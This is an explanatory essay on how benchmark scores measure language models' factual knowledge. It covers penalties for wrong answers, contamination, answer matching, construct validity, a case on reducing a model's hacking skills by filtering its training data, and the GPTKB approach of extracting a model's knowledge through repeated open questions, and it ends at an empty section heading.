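If a test has no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can't lower a model's score. With a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, which might suit a medical product better.

Real rankings also change with the scoring rule. When AA-Omniscience launched, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on net score with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or 49% of the whole test, so its net score was about −10. On FACTS Parametric, o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5, at 57.0% to 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, and scored higher on F1, at 59.7 to 57.6.

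When a test penalizes wrong answers, a model that never answers can outrank most models that do. Its net score would be 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' first ranking.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, but the rate is calculated only over the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up at most about 2.3% of the test.

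A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In early December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on net score, had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Fable knows a great deal but often answers when it shouldn't, and a buyer couldn't tell that from either figure alone.

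### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions and answers were in the model's training text. A model that learns the boiling point of triphosgene from a copy of the test gets a higher score but is no better on similar facts that the test leaves out. Learning the same fact from Wikipedia isn't contamination, since the test is supposed to detect such knowledge.

If a model would get a share s of the questions right without help, and it has memorized the answers to a share L, its score becomes

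s + L(1 − s)

With s at 50% and L at 20%, the score rises to 60%. Contamination raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's, so it also narrows the gaps between models.

Test makers usually keep some questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Google keeps half of FACTS Parametric private, and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform, runs the tests. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and has compared models' scores on the public and private ones. Across 86 models in October 2026, the two sets of net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, those scores should have been higher.

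This is good evidence against widespread leakage, but it doesn't rule out a developer training a model on many questions of the same style from the same kinds of source, which would raise both scores. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified offer less protection because anyone can download all of their questions and answers.

### Right answers marked wrong

Contamination makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is, while strict answer matching makes it look less knowledgeable. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. A model was asked what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of and answered "marble". The answer key listed "Tuckahoe marble", so exact matching marked the answer wrong, although it was true and only less specific.

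Their remedy changes how the model writes its answer. Software first collects possible answers from a knowledge base, with one standard name for each. As the model generates its answer token by token, the software blocks any token that doesn't continue a name on the list. The model then produced "Tuckahoe marble", which matched the key. On 19,137 questions about people, places and other subjects with Wikipedia pages, the method raised Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 33.0%, slightly above the larger model's score without the method. (These are also F1 scores, but they combine precision and recall over questions that may have several answers.)

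Part of the gain probably comes from the list itself, which rules out some wrong answers and may supply a name the model wouldn't have produced unaided. This makes the task more like recognition. A model that answers "Tuckahoe marble" when given the list might not have been able to name the type of marble in an ordinary conversation. The 13.7-point gain is therefore an uncertain measure of how much knowledge strict matching had missed.

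LLM judges have reduced the problem because they can accept different wordings, but they haven't eliminated it. In the SimpleQA Verified table, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions when the key allowed a range for numbers. Judges also grade borderline answers inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade the same answers ten times and examined those whose grades varied most. One was an answer to a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The key gave 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

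### The case for these tests

Question sets are practical for comparing models because they are cheap to run, with short questions and answers, and give repeatable results. When Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, the net scores hardly changed. Artificial Analysis uses the same prompts and standard settings for all models and gives them no search tool on this test, which removes many of the differences in setup that make scores hard to compare.

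Test builders work out the right answers before they test a model. For FACTS Parametric, three people checked each answer against the web. A tester who instead collects whatever statements a model makes has to check afterwards whether each one is true, which is slow and sometimes impossible.

A test can have a separate score for each subject it covers. AA-Omniscience has scores for six fields, and at launch three developers each had a model that led in at least one field. A law firm can choose a model by its law score, because the model with the best overall score may not be the best in law.

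## Why a test score does not tell you which facts a model knows

A test can have clear questions, accurate reference answers and no contamination, and its score still won't tell a reader whether the model knows when Mohammed Racim was born. That is true even if the question is on the test. The argument has three premises:

1. A score counts a model's correct answers but doesn't identify them.
2. A test covers only the facts that its designers chose to ask about.
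3. A test may measure something other than what its name suggests.

There is a reasonable objection to each, and some of the objections partly succeed.

### The same score from different answers

Two models with equal scores don't necessarily know the same facts. If each gets 90 of the same 100 questions right, they may have as few as 80 correct answers in common. The number of different sets of 90 correct answers is

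100! / (90! × 10!) = 17,310,309,456,440

or about 17 trillion, and every one of them gives a score of 90%.

Real models usually share more correct answers than the minimum. If their errors were unrelated, two models that each scored 90 would share about 81 correct answers (90% of 90), and they share more if both fail on the same obscure subjects. But even a small difference in which questions they get right can matter to a customer. When a developer replaces a model that scored 90 with one that scores 92, the new model may have gained ten right answers and lost eight. A company that had checked the old model's answers about its products can't assume that the new model will also answer correctly.

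A score would identify the right answers if every model found the same questions hard. With 100 questions in order of difficulty, a model that scored 90 would know the easiest 90. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, uses a looser version of this idea. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula from Smith and colleagues. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 50% chance if the difficulty is 2. Even if the formula fits perfectly, then, it gives only a probability for each question, and for some questions that is no better than a coin toss. Models also seem to differ in what they find hard, since no single model led in every field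 of AA-Omniscience at launch.

Testers could publish a model's answer to every question along with its overall score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* after running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Their dataset includes each model's output and score on individual questions, so a reader can see which of those questions each model got right. Test designers who keep their questions private to prevent contamination can't do this without revealing them.

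The resulting list is also short. Desai and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark, and only 17 of the benchmarks were about capabilities, so there are at most 17,000 such answers per model. Many of those answers are to questions that test reasoning or reading comprehension. Even a complete log would list only facts that someone put on a test.

### Facts nobody thought to ask about

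*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "availability bias" to tests of language models, because designers ask about subjects that come to mind or appear in a convenient dataset. The paper credits the term to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. For instance, people tend to think that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K are easier to think of.

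Tversky and Kahneman described an error of judgment, which differs somewhat from the limited coverage of a test. A test's coverage is limited even if its designer is fully aware of the limits. A reader makes an error of judgment by treating the score as a measure of everything the model knows.

To look beyond existing tests, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for facts about one person, then for facts about the people, places and things in its answers, and so on. The model knew a lot about art periods and hobbies, which existing knowledge bases don't cover. The team estimated that 63% of the subjects it described had no entry in Wikidata, a large volunteer-built knowledge base that is a common source of test questions.

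Some of those subjects don't exist, but many do. Another language model, judging from web searches, confirmed about 74% of all the subjects. Since only 37% were in Wikidata, at least another 37% were apparently real and missing from it. These are estimates from samples, and a few subjects may be in Wikidata under another name. Still, a test with questions drawn only from Wikidata would have missed much of what this model could talk about, no matter how many questions it had.

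The invented subjects are also a problem for test designers. GPT-4o-mini made up fictional characters such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", apparently by adding new numbers to a familiar name. A designer has little reason to write a question about such a character, because the question would have no correct answer.

### What a random sample can show

Opinion pollsters can't interview a whole country, so they choose about a thousand people at random. A tester could choose facts the same way, and then the designer's interests would no longer decide what is on the test. The arithmetic supports this objection. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, the margin of error is

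1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. Its accuracy on the full list from which the tester drew the questions is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. This holds whether the list has a hundred thousand facts or a billion.

The tester needs a list of facts to sample from. Sampling from Wikidata, which has about 1.62 billion statements, would give a sound estimate of how much of Wikidata the model knows. But nobody has a list of all facts, and it isn't clear how to count them. For example, "Vienna lies on the Danube" and "The Danube flows through Vienna" could be one fact or two.

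The tester also has to decide how much each fact counts. Suppose a model knows 95% of the facts people often ask about and 45% of the rest. If popular facts make up a tenth of the list and every fact counts equally, the model scores 50%. If facts count in proportion to how often people ask about them, and nine tenths of people's questions are about the popular ones, it scores 90%. Both scores are correct, so a reader has to know which weighting the tester used.

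Few benchmarks come close to meeting these conditions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, while 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results. A margin of error is easy to calculate for any test, but without random sampling it doesn't clearly apply to any larger set of facts.

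Even a perfect random sample leaves most of a model's gaps unidentified. If the list has a million facts and the model knows 90% of them, there are 100,000 it doesn't know, and a sample of 1,000 will identify about 100. The sample can also miss a whole subject. Suppose the model knows nothing about beekeeping, which accounts for one fact in a thousand. The chance that the sample contains no question about beekeeping is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Testers can avoid this by sampling each subject separately, but only for the subjects they think to include.

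### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about what the test is supposed to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity as a measure of spelling but much less as a measure of intelligence.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made an early case that popular AI benchmarks had this problem in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that researchers treated certain benchmarks like this museum, using ImageNet, a huge set of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general ability. They called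 the tasks in such benchmarks "samples of convenience" because teams had assembled them from whatever was easily available.

That was a position paper with two main examples, and it accepted that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes. Bean and colleagues later checked how common such problems were. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts review the rest. The 445 they kept each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

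| What Bean and colleagues looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% gave one |
| Agreement on that definition | 47.8% of the definitions were contested |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% gave some |
| Complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% used them |

The percentages are approximate because the reviews involved judgment. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover newer knowledge tests such as AA-Omniscience.

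One common fault is that a test also measures something irrelevant. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, such as JSON. A model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong can lose the point. The questions can also be easier than the task they stand for. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

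Desai and colleagues used test scores to check whether tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning measure different things. If they do, two knowledge tests should rank models more similarly than a knowledge test and a reasoning test do. In their data, the rankings were often just as similar across the two kinds of test. A version of the item response formula with one ability per model also predicted the answers to both kinds of question about as well as a version with separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning.

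Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, seemed to belong in a different category, because accuracy on it tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Some of its questions are about people whose description doesn't contain the answer. For example, a question might state that Maria and John both go to the gym and ask which of them is strong. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

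However, similar rankings don't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Children's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, for example. Large models are better than small ones at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate out this general ability. Their results support the more modest conclusion that when one model beats another on a "knowledge" test, this is weak evidence that its advantage is in knowledge specifically.

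Short factual questions leave much less room for this kind of confusion. If a model without search gives August 26, 1910 as Mother Teresa's date of birth, it has stated the fact. Construct validity is a bigger problem for bias and reasoning, which are harder to define. But it also becomes a problem for factual tests when someone adds up the answers and labels the total. A "law" score comes from a particular set of legal questions, so a firm in Vienna would want to know how many were about Austrian law.

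### Claims that a model lacks knowledge

Scores are weakest as evidence that a model doesn't know something. One right answer, if it isn't a guess, shows that a model can produce a fact, but no number of wrong answers proves that it can't. Suppose a developer has a list of 10,000 dangerous facts and tests a model on 300 chosen at random, and it gets them all wrong. A model that knew 100 of the 10,000 facts would still have about a 5% chance of this result. The developer can be fairly confident that the model knows no more than about 100 of the facts, but that could still be too many.

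Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is a good test of how much a score can show. The model is open-weight, so Moonshot can't take it back once people have downloaded it. To limit misuse, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house hacking test:

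| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The tasks described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

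The first and third rows are a rare comparison of a model with and without the removed data. They suggest that the cuts reduced its hacking skill a little, but the drop may not be real. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved, although 42 or 63 tasks would fit as well. If there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, which could easily be chance. It would still have solved ten more than Kimi K3, which is much harder to explain by chance. The released model is therefore far better at this kind of hacking than its predecessor, even after the cuts.

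The test shows much less about which facts the model retained. A model is given the source code, so it may find the flaw by analyzing the code, without remembering anything about past attacks. Another model might know that Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, exposed the memory of web servers in 2014, but be unable to write a working attack. If the cuts did cause the drop, the model may have lost facts, or it may only have had less practice using them.

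Many of the facts about security that Kimi K3 learned from its original training text are probably still in Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, though later training may have made them harder to retrieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that Moonshot trained the older model further. According to Maier, the company made its cuts in two later stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

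To find out, testers could ask both versions closed-book questions about known flaws and methods of attack, in several wordings and formats, with thinking on and off. If the version without the cuts answered a question that the released version failed in every form, that would be decent evidence that the cuts had removed the fact or made it very hard to retrieve. Outsiders can question the released model but would need Moonshot's help to test the other version.

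Most descriptions of the release accurately reflect what the test measures. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) refers to reduced "cyber-offensive capabilities", and Constantin's headline is about skills. Reading them to mean that the model no longer knows how attacks work would go beyond the evidence.

Even a score of zero can mislead. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 achieved the top result on none of 41 tasks on ExploitBench, another hacking test, while the strongest comparison models achieved it on an average of 20. NIST gives Kimi K3 an overall ExploitBench score of 32%, presumably for reaching intermediate steps. But Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, each of which required a working attack, so someone who saw only the zero might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't write one.

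### When a score is enough

Many decisions depend only on an average. If a company's customers ask questions similar to those on a test, and a model gets 90% of the test right, the company can expect about 1,000 wrong or missing answers for every 10,000 questions. It can decide how many people to hire to handle complaints without knowing which questions the model will fail to answer correctly.

Scores are also useful for deciding whether to upgrade. Moonshot reported that on its own test of deliberately difficult prompts, 8.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's claims were false, compared with 23.4% for Kimi K3. That is a good reason to expect fewer errors from the new model, but not to trust any particular claim. The error rate in ordinary use will also be different.

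A company might also use two models and hope that each will fill the other's gaps. The scores are almost no help in predicting whether this will work, because two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly could together answer anywhere from 90 to all 100, depending on how much their errors overlap.

| Decision | Is a score enough? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model for general questions | Usually, if the test resembles what users ask |
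| Estimating how many answers will be wrong | Yes, on the same condition |
| Choosing a model for one field | Only if there is a separate score based on enough questions from that field |
| Combining two models | No, the company needs their answers to individual questions |
| Deciding which documents to give a model | No, the company needs to know which facts are missing or wrong |
| Publishing a statement from a model | No, someone has to check the statement |
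| Confirming that a model has lost private or dangerous facts | No, testers have to look for those facts in several ways, and may still miss some |

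## Extracting a model's facts by repeated open questions

A test question asks for one fact about a subject, whereas an open question names only the subject and doesn't specify which facts to state. Researchers can then ask about each person, place or organization in the answer, and repeat this with each new answer. When they do this on a large scale and store the answers as a knowledge base or a set of articles, they call it materialization. The result is a factual inventory, a list of the statements a model makes.

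### An early version with GPT-3

*Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) describes LMCRAWL, software that extracted small networks of facts from GPT-3. For each subject, it first prompted the model for the relations that applied, such as "place of birth", and then for the object of each one. Some of the examples in the prompts had the answer "Don't know", to indicate that guessing wasn't required. The software also paraphrased its prompts to extract more facts. The team started from dozens of subjects and followed relations two steps out from each. Precision was between 82% and 92%.

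Asking a separate question about each relation becomes expensive on a large scale. If 3 million subjects had 20 relations each, it would take 63 million questions, including one per subject to find its relations. Hu and colleagues, who built the knowledge base from GPT-4o-mini, instead asked for everything about a subject at once, which would take 3 million.

### How the procedure works

Their procedure has six steps:

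1. Put a starting subject, called the seed, in a queue.
2. Take the next subject from the queue and ask the model for all the facts it knows about it, as triples.
3. Sort the objects of those triples into entities, which are named things such as people, companies and films, and everything else, such as dates, numbers and phrases.
4. Add each entity to the queue unless it has been there before.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty or the run reaches a limit.
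6. Merge duplicates.

The software works through the queue in order, so it finishes everything one step from the seed before starting on things two steps away. Things at the same distance from the seed form a layer.

The first knowledge base, GPTKB, started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who proposed in 1945 that people organize knowledge by links. The model returned 41 triples about him, including (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT) and (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Everett, MA). It also gave the number of his children, but was off by one. The software added MIT and Everett to the queue, but not the number. In the second layer, it asked about MIT, Everett and the other entities from the first answer. One of the new answers mentioned Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, so the software queued him too, and Kyoto appeared after three steps.

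In early attempts without the third step, the software drifted into translations and facts about words, because so many of the objects were ordinary phrases. Sorting the objects can be hard. For example, "01099" is both a postal code in Dresden and the name of a band. If the software classifies the name as a postal code, it never asks about the band, and the inventory omits whatever the model knows about it.

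The first GPTKB merged duplicate relations and entities only at the end. The model had used 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf", and software reduced them to 567,000. The software also merged two people's entries if they had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common, a rule meant for pairs such as "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy". The rule didn't work for rivers, which have no birth dates, so the Elbe still had five entries under slightly different names. Three listed its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

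### Three large runs

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. For version 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) extracted the facts from GPT-5.1 and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort and match names.

| | GPTKB | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
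| Published | 2024 | 2025 | August 2026 |
| Model that stated the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost of using the models | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

No run continued until the queue was empty, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5.1 knows less than GPT-4.1. The first two runs stopped at the tenth layer. Version 2.0 stopped after asking about roughly 1 million of its 1.6 million entities. It also merged duplicates as it went, so it didn't collect the same facts again under a second name.

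Published averages and counts also depend on which entities they include. The published average of 38.4 triples per entity for version 2.0 covers only the entities that the software asked about. Over all 1.6 million entities, the average is 24. For the first GPTKB, the software asked about 5.8 million subjects, but the count of 2.9 million leaves out the half that got empty answers.

### Munich the city and *Munich* the film

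Software that identifies things by name alone merges different things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's 2005 film *Munich*, and splits one thing that has two names, such as "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region". These mistakes can badly distort a count. When Hu and colleagues identified entities by name alone, the eurozone had 365 members in their data. It has 30 in version 2.0, and the correct number is 21.

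Disambiguation means working out which thing a name refers to. In version 2.0, every entity has a number, a name, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. The city of Munich is number E21335, described as "The capital of the German state of Bavaria". Suppose the model then states that "Munich" is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric. The software finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows them to GPT-5-mini, along with their descriptions and the new triple. GPT-5-mini can choose one of the five, answer that none fits, or say it isn't sure. A city can't be an actor's notable work, so none fits. GPT-5.1 then uses the triple and its own knowledge to describe the new entity as "A 2005 historical drama thriller film".

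In the second round of matching, the software looks only at entities with exactly the same name and picks the five with the most similar descriptions. This finds the right entity when it was already recorded but not among the first five. It matters most for names such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 separate entities share. If GPT-5-mini again finds no match, the film gets its own number. When the film's turn comes in the queue, the prompt includes its description, so the model gives facts about the film and not the city.

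The software also matches similar names one at a time. If it handled "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, before either was on file, neither could match the other and the city would get two entries. Matching takes far more calls than asking the questions. Of the 47.7 million calls in the run, only about 1 million were used to ask for facts.

Hu and colleagues checked 100 decisions of each kind by hand:

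| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merging two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merging two mentions with different names | 91% |
| Keeping apart two entities with the same name | 100% |
| Keeping apart entities with different names | 95% |

For the last row, they looked for duplicates only among the 20 most similar names, so the true figure may be lower. The 91% matters more for an inventory, because a wrong merge can turn a correct statement into a false one. In one of the errors in the 98% group, GPT-5.1 stated that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, an Italian duke whose mother had that name. The software attached the statement to a different Eleonora Gonzaga, an empress who lived a century later. A reader of the knowledge base would blame the model for a mistake that the matching introduced.

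Accuracy was lower with other models and narrower topics. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a web tool that lets anyone run the procedure on a chosen topic and model. In tests with open models, 78% of 61 sampled merges were correct (confidence interval 66% to 89%). Most errors joined related things, such as "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", and the Babylonian god Shamash.

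### Whether the process ends

The large runs stopped early, so they don't show whether a model would ever run out of new subjects. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on three topics small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They told the model to return nothing for a subject outside the topic. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs ended on their own, typically in two to three hours.

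On Babylon, two of the five other models also finished, and three didn't:

| Model | Runs that ended | Average number of entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 |

The team stopped the unfinished runs after 96 hours. Some had drifted off topic. Llama 4 Scout's run, for example, included an entry for Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken got stuck on a king's name and kept adding a syllable, "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each longer version counted as a new entity. GPT-4.1-mini also failed to finish in Italian, German and French. In Italian, it kept producing longer names for things it had already listed. For example, it listed "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian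 period".

Later tests complicate these results. Giordano and colleagues completed runs on Babylon in Italian and German with Llama 3.3 70B, even without disambiguation. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in about an hour in the earlier study, was still producing new entities when they stopped it after six hours. The two studies differed in the model used to sort the objects, among other things, so whether a run ends seems to depend on the whole setup. The largest run to end by itself covered Germany, starting from Berlin. It took 6.3 days and produced 223,237 triples on 29,423 entities.

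Nobody has finished a run without a topic limit. Giordano and Razniewski suggest a way to judge how much of an unfinished run is complete. Their topics ended within about 20 layers, so if a run stops at layer 50, any topic it reached by layer 30 should be complete. By that reasoning, the tenth-layer limit of the first two GPTKB runs was too low to guarantee a complete account of a topic as deep as Babylon. Even when a run ends because its queue is empty, the model may know more about every subject it covered.

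### Whether repeated runs agree

Giordano and Razniewski ran each topic ten times with the same settings. The number of entities was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 12% to 18% of the average. To compare the entities themselves, they used the Jaccard index:

J = names in both runs / names in either run

J averaged 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the DAX 40. If two Babylon runs have 1,670 names each and J is 0.33, they share about 830 names, so about half of the names in each run are missing from the other.

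Some of the missing names appear in different words, as with "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When the team also counted names with nearly the same meaning, the share with a match rose only to 58%. In one pair of runs, 1,060 names appeared only in the first, and 152 of them had a close match in the second. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but "variably expressed". But in their figures, wording seems to explain only a small part of the difference, although their strict test for a close match may have missed some matches.

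The queue is probably a bigger cause. The team looked at 20 entities missing from a second run, and the most common reason was that the run had never reached the subject that led to them. If the model leaves one king out of an answer, the software may never ask about him or the people he would have led to. The bull of heaven from Babylonian myth, listed as "Celestial Bull", had seven triples in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight. A subject's absence from one run is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know it. Results were more stable for well-known entities, with a J of 0.51 for the most popular quarter and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata.

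The team then changed one setting at a time for Babylon:

| What changed between runs | Variation in number of entities | J | Share with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed | 10% | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 8% | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 43% | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language | 90% | 0.06 | 28% |

Changing the seed or the temperature made no more difference than rerunning the same setup, but changing the language made a huge difference. GPT-4.1-mini listed 412 entities in Turkish and 11,759 in Italian before the team stopped it, and it surely doesn't know 28 times as much about Babylon in Italian as in Turkish. The last two figures in the language row come from machine translations into English, which would have added some mismatches.

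The model row covers only the three models that finished. Runs from different models overlapped almost as much (0.27) as repeated runs of the same model (0.33), which is a problem for anyone who wants an inventory of one particular model's facts. The 0.27 probably includes a few pairs of runs from the same model, so the real gap may be wider. Still, if a fact appears in one model's list and not in another's, the difference may well be due to chance.

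The extracted lists agreed more when the team kept only entities that appeared in each of three runs. The share of entities in one such list with a close match in another rose from 58% to 75%, but the lists were shorter, with about 560 to 690 entities instead of 1,670. This filter is close to the rule of counting a statement as known only if the model produces it repeatedly.

The large GPTKB runs don't meet that rule, because they ask about each subject only once. However, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 triples in 52 cases and about 38 in another 32. A typical triple from the 52 shorter answers appeared in only 14 of them. Running GPTKB version 2.0 ten times would cost about $70,000, which a large developer could afford but most universities could not.

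### The "epistemic twin" proposal

In *Epistemic Twins*, Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose building a large, readable approximation of each model's knowledge, which they call its epistemic twin. Benchmarks test tasks that someone chose in advance, and interpretability research traces outputs back to particular weights. With either method, they argue, "one must know what to look for to find it". A twin would record the model's facts before anyone had a hypothesis, and researchers could look for patterns in it later. According to Giordano and colleagues, twins should eventually come with models, much as model cards do.

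The argument is strongest on subject matter, since the first GPTKB has 24,000 triples stating someone's hobbies even though nobody asked GPT-4o-mini about hobbies. A stored knowledge base also lets researchers investigate new questions without querying the model again. For example, one query to version 1.5 shows that GPT-4.1 described about 1.08 million entities as persons and 120,000 as films.

But the experimenter's choices still affect what turns up, starting with the prompt. In the prompt for the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues wrote that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one 5 or 10. In the result, 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the rest are close to one of those numbers. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to know ten things about each of 860,000 subjects. Hu and colleagues had added the numbers because the model otherwise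 gave a similar number of triples for every subject, so leaving them out wouldn't reveal the true amounts either.

GPTKB Studio has one setting for the number of facts (few, medium or many) and another for how readily to merge names. With cautious merging, Llama 3.3 70B had 1,104 entities for Babylon instead of 662. Models also differ in how much they write. In short test runs on Babylon, Llama 3.3 70B gave about 10 triples per subject and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave about 106. Some of that gap may be due to a difference in knowledge, but some is surely due to a tendency to give longer answers.

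Other facts fit poorly into triples. "Chemnitz is 75 km from Dresden" involves two cities and a distance, so GPT-5.1 had to make up a relation called "distanceToDresden". An explanation of why a war began would fit even less well. The prompt also includes an instruction to return nothing if the subject isn't a named thing, so what a model knows about beekeeping, for example, appears only in facts about particular people, places or products.

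The choice of seed seems to matter least, though this may hold only within one topic. Hu and colleagues point out that general knowledge is densely connected, and cite research in which the largest connected part of Wikipedia contained more than 93% of its pages. Questioning that starts from Vannevar Bush, or any other well-connected seed, would miss subjects with no link to that part.

A twin also contains only what a model states in answer to open questions. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 often failed to recall facts it had encoded even when asked specific questions, and an open question gives a model less help. A twin would also miss the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in models' internal states. Hu and colleagues accept that their method gives a lower bound on what a model knows. Strictly, that applies only to the true statements, since the list also contains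 false ones.

A twin can reveal subjects that nobody would have put on a test, but the prompt and the format determine which kinds of fact it can contain, and how many. The claim that a twin doesn't depend on what the experimenter looks for is therefore too strong.

### Who else has tried it

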